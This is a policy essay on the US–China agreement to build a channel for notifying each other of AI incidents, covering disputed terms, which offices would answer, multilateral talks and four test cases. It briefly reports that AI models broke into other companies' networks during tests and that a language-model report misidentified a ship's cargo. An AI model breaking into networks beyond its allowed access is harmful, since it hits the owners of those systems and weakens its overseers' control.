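China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and recent US actions have given it reason to worry. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an AI supply-chain agreement that the United States had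 signed with nine other countries. She replied that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, as Zeng (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

American officials have the opposite worry. Responsible Statecraft reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary who has led the AI talks with China, has argued that the real threat to AI safety is letting any other nation set the global standard. An official who believes this will ask what China might learn about American models from an incident report. A notice that a model has broken into a foreign network, for example, also reveals that the model can do so. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* adds that the same model can advance research and help to produce lethal effects, so negotiators cannot easily separate commercial secrets from military ones.

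These suspicions have already spoiled the first formal talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments, held in Geneva in May 2024. American officials complained about China's misuse of the technology, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions.

A notice can be useful while revealing little. It could list the affected network, the time, the internet addresses involved and whether the activity has stopped, most of which the victim could find in its own logs. It would leave out how the model works and how it got into the network. The victim will want to know how the model got in so that it can close the gap, but technical staff from the two sides could discuss that in a later, slower exchange.

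Negotiators can also keep the channel separate from the dispute over chips. The US left export controls out of its September offer, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The November chip rules make this separation somewhat harder to maintain. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the two countries' improved relations. But Xi met Trump three days after the announcement, and Beijing has not publicly withdrawn from the channel.

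### When the same words mean different things

In September the White House announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government kept calling it AI. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any person, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that a patrol boat's image-recognition software doesn't qualify. The new term may still be harmless, since Trump uses it for the whole technology.

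The gap is wider for weapons. Under the US directive, a weapon that picks its own targets is autonomous even if an operator can halt it. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, one of which was that nobody can stop the weapon after it starts. A boat that chooses its own targets but obeys a recall order is therefore autonomous under the US definition but not the Chinese one. If both governments signed a ban on autonomous weapons and applied their own definitions, only the United States would have to give up such boats.

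Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen has a similar problem. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also described the agreement as a rule that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. If the first version is taken literally and "SI" covers all automation, every US warship with its Phalanx gun on automatic breaks it. Depending on what "major" means, the second would allow almost any operation smaller than a campaign to begin without a person involved.

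A glossary is the usual remedy for disagreement over terms. The five recognised nuclear powers published one in 2015 after several years of work led by China. Worked examples would be quicker. Each side could take the same 20 invented incidents and mark privately which ones it would report, within what time, and to whom. Negotiators could then use the cases on which the two sides disagreed to identify which words need more work. The exercise would reveal very little about either side's real forces.

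An agreed statement can also hide a change in practice. AsiaOne reports that Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons an important point of convergence, but also saw signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

### Who handles AI in each capital

In China, the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control handles AI along with nuclear weapons and missiles, so a Chinese diplomat knows which colleague to ask about an AI incident. The United States has no equivalent office. The National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share the work, and an American diplomat may have to ask several of them, each of which knows about part of the problem.

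This matters less than it first seems, because the Department of Arms Control doesn't command any Chinese forces, which answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. In September Bessent negotiated with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier responsible for economic affairs, and neither the department nor its American counterparts led the talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presents the two men's exchanges on AI as part of consultations on trade. Their involvement gave the proposal quick access to both leaders, but neither Bessent nor He runs an office that could order a patrol boat to hold fire.

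This obstacle is the easiest to remove because each government can act alone. Washington could give the AI channel to the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which already relays other agencies' messages, without first deciding which agency is in charge of AI. China presumably has an office that exchanges missile launch notices with Russia, and could use it the same way.

### The multilateral record

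Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for 13 years. The talks work by consensus, so one state can block a text. A group of experts agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, but they are not legally binding. On 21 November 2026, governments decided to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draft them, as The Science Diplomat reported that month. They did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

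Voluntary declarations have lost support among the states that matter most in a crisis. The United States and China both backed a call for responsible military AI at a conference in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the more detailed document that followed in Seoul in 2024, and neither country signed the declaration from the third conference, in Spain in February 2026.

Prospects for wider rules did not improve in Shenzhen. Trump told other leaders there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chinese officials also support multilateral talks. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and that weapons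 should stay under human control.

The UN talks could produce definitions that two rivals might accept more easily because neither wrote them. They could also include other navies that operate in the same waters, since a Japanese or Philippine boat can start an incident as easily as an American one. But they are a poor place to set up a hotline between two particular watch floors. Washington and Beijing agreed to their incident channel within a week of the American offer, but that speed left them with an agreement whose published version is only a few sentences long.

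### From a scholar's proposal to a presidential agreement

A June 2024 article in Lawfare had already argued that governments should prepare to contain AI incidents as well as prevent them, and that crisis tools such as hotlines could help.

In the second week of September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang proposed a dedicated US–China military hotline for AI incidents along with his red lines. The proposals came out of a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University had convened since 2019. Jiang was worried about automated exchanges in cyberspace, in which one country's defensive software responds to something suspicious and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has understood what happened. Over the hotline, a government could tell its rival that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. These resemble the answers in the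 "ordered or not" field of an incident form.

On 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in Manhattan and proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent explained that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

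Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Late on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", with the next exchange to take place "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council published its version on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which ChinaTechNews.com republished, compares the two. In the Chinese version the channel is for "AI incidents" and the next exchange would be "in November". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also refers to "AI-related incidents" and gives November for the next exchange.

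Neither version defines "incident". A separate Chinese account of the leaders' meeting includes the statement that AI must stay under human control, but does not link it to the channel.

### What happened in October and November

Chinese negotiators apparently regarded the September agreement as unfinished. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported on 2 October that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November. Its article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposes that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what happens if one side does not comply. This is a good agenda, and more precise than anything either government has published. The account does not officially speak for the Chinese state,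 so its list is best read as a sign of what some Chinese officials want.

A penalty for failing to report, the last item on that list, would be the hardest to agree on. It would turn a voluntary measure into something closer to a treaty obligation, which Trump has shown no interest in. It could also discourage reporting, because a government that is late with one notice might hide the incident to avoid the penalty.

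Bessent described the American plan in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), based on the text the Treasury released, reports that he presented AI alongside new boards for trade and investment. He expected the meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said the two sides would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, which he still described as something to establish seven weeks after the summit.

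Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition". Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement on human involvement would work.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Five days after the leaders met, the caption to Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026) still described the next round as set for that month. By early December there was no public sign of a separate session, its attendees or any decisions. The governments may regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, or officials may have met in private. Either way, none of the questions on Yuyuan Tantian's list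 has a public answer.

### Four incidents the channel might have to handle

The published wording is too short to interpret closely, but applying it to particular cases shows what the negotiators still have to decide. The first incident in the table is hypothetical, though American companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. The second happened, the third resembles the case that worried Jiang, and the fourth is the invented naval encounter.

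| Incident | Does the published wording cover it? | Who would know first? | What a message could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company's model breaks into a Chinese firm's network during a test | Very probably | The company or the victim, perhaps weeks later | Show that no government ordered it |
| An analyst's chatbot misidentifies a Chinese ship's cargo, and US forces prepare to board | Unclear | US officials, if they check the report | A question about the cargo might expose the mistake |
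| One side's automated cyber defence disables part of the other's missile warning network | Probably, if the channel covers military systems | The victim, which may not know the cause | Prevent retaliation against a supposed attack |
| A patrol boat's software mistakes a turn for an attack, and the boat fires | Unclear | Both navies' watch officers | Explain the shot while the crewed ships are still holding back |

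American officials seem to have the first case in mind. Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That is a reasonable place to begin, since such incidents have occurred and neither government wants to be blamed for one it did not order.

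The second case came closer to a military clash. Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that a US Special Operations Command analyst used a language model to write the report on the ship's cargo. Biddle complains that public debate has focused on AI escaping human control and largely ignored this episode. The complaint is fair, and it applies to the channel too. Nothing escaped anyone's control in this case, and China had nothing to see before the boarding. A duty to report would not have helped much, because the Americans did not know they had made a mistake.

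A right to ask questions might have helped. If an American officer could have used the channel to ask what the ship was carrying, the answer would have been a reason to recheck the report. China could have lied, and the question would have warned the ship that someone was watching it, but those drawbacks are acceptable when the alternative is boarding another country's vessel based on one document. Two sentences modelled on the 1971 US–Soviet agreement would be enough to add such a right.

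The fourth case depends on whether "AI incident" covers weapons. If it does, the wording must also cover software that is clearly not super intelligence. A trigger based on effects, such as a shot or a collision involving an uncrewed craft, would avoid the problem.

### Who would answer, and how soon

Neither government has said publicly which office will run the channel or what should follow an alert. The choice of office will largely determine which incidents the channel can handle. If the Treasury and He Lifeng's staff answer, it will work for incidents between companies that officials can discuss over several days. If military watch floors answer, it could help with the boats. An office like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center could handle both if it had standing instructions on whom to wake.

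There is no agreed time limit for "prompt" either. According to Al-Sayed, some of the year's cyber breaches by advanced AI models became known only months later. Requiring governments to pass on a warning within an hour would do little to shorten such delays, because they happen inside the company. The channel therefore needs a deadline for companies to tell their government and a much shorter one for the government to tell its rival.

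At present the first deadline hardly exists at the federal level. Al-Sayed describes US regulation of AI models as light, with companies only encouraged to give the government access to them. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out such measures while Washington moves more slowly. California cannot run a hotline to Beijing, but the incident reports it collects could provide information to send over one.

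The Chinese side may instead be slow because agreeing on a response in Beijing "may take days if not longer", as Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University expects. The AI channel has no established practices yet, so it is a good opportunity to negotiate pre-approved replies.

### Military systems, pauses and disclosure

Jiang proposed a military hotline. The channel the governments have agreed to is narrower, or at least vaguer, since neither published text describes it as military. ABC News reported that at the same summit the two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications. They may intend to use one channel for companies' models and the other for armed forces.

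Separate channels would suit most incidents, but the third case in the table shows the risk. A victim whose warning network has just failed cannot know whether a company's model, a military tool or a criminal caused the failure, and so does not know which line to use. Each office should therefore be required to accept any message and pass it to the other at once.

The agreement on human involvement is the closest the two governments have come to a pause threshold for conventional forces. If Bessent's description is accurate, it extends the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to all major military operations, which would be progress. Like that statement, though, it does not specify who must decide, how long that person should have, or what the machine does if nobody answers. Xi's public remarks in Shenzhen were more general and concerned keeping AI under human control. A patrol boat returning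 fire would not ordinarily count as a major military operation, so the agreement would not have changed the naval encounter.

On disclosure, the two sides expect to compare methods of testing models before release, which could make each more confident that the other's companies catch dangerous behaviour early. But this would not help a Chinese captain know whether the American boat ahead fires on its own. So far, neither government has published a commitment to tell the other which of its forces are automated.

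### What to expect of the channel

Lonergan argues that the agreement should be judged as a confidence-building measure. It does not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and it has no means of enforcement or verification. As a confidence-building measure, it has to make one government somewhat less likely to misread the other, but it doesn't have to prevent an arms race or stop a determined attacker. The channel has not been connected yet, so it cannot reduce the risk of misreading.

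She also notes that China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. This could complicate efforts to define an incident. Beijing may want to include a foreign chatbot that spreads political material in China, and Washington would almost certainly refuse to treat speech as a security incident. Limiting the first list of incidents to intrusions, weapons and physical damage would avoid this dispute.

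Al-Sayed goes further, arguing that a channel modelled on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable. She is right that Washington cannot report what it does not know, but "pointless" is too strong. Armed forces own their patrol boats and cyber tools, so a government can report on those without any new law. The victim of a breach also often finds it first. China could ask whether an intrusion came from an American model, and Washington could ask the few companies able to build such a model. The answer would come more slowly than under compulsory reporting, but it might still arrive before anyone retaliated.

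The most practical advice is in the title of an essay that Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology published hours before the White House's fact sheet: *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). Treaties require the routine messages that keep the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in practice, but the AI channel has no such treaty. The two governments could begin with a daily test message, a monthly notice that neither has an incident to report, and warnings before large cyber exercises, none of which requires a definition of AI, SI or a major risk.

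Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They are unlikely to agree there on what human control means, but they could each name an office to answer the line and have the two offices exchange a first message before the end of the year.
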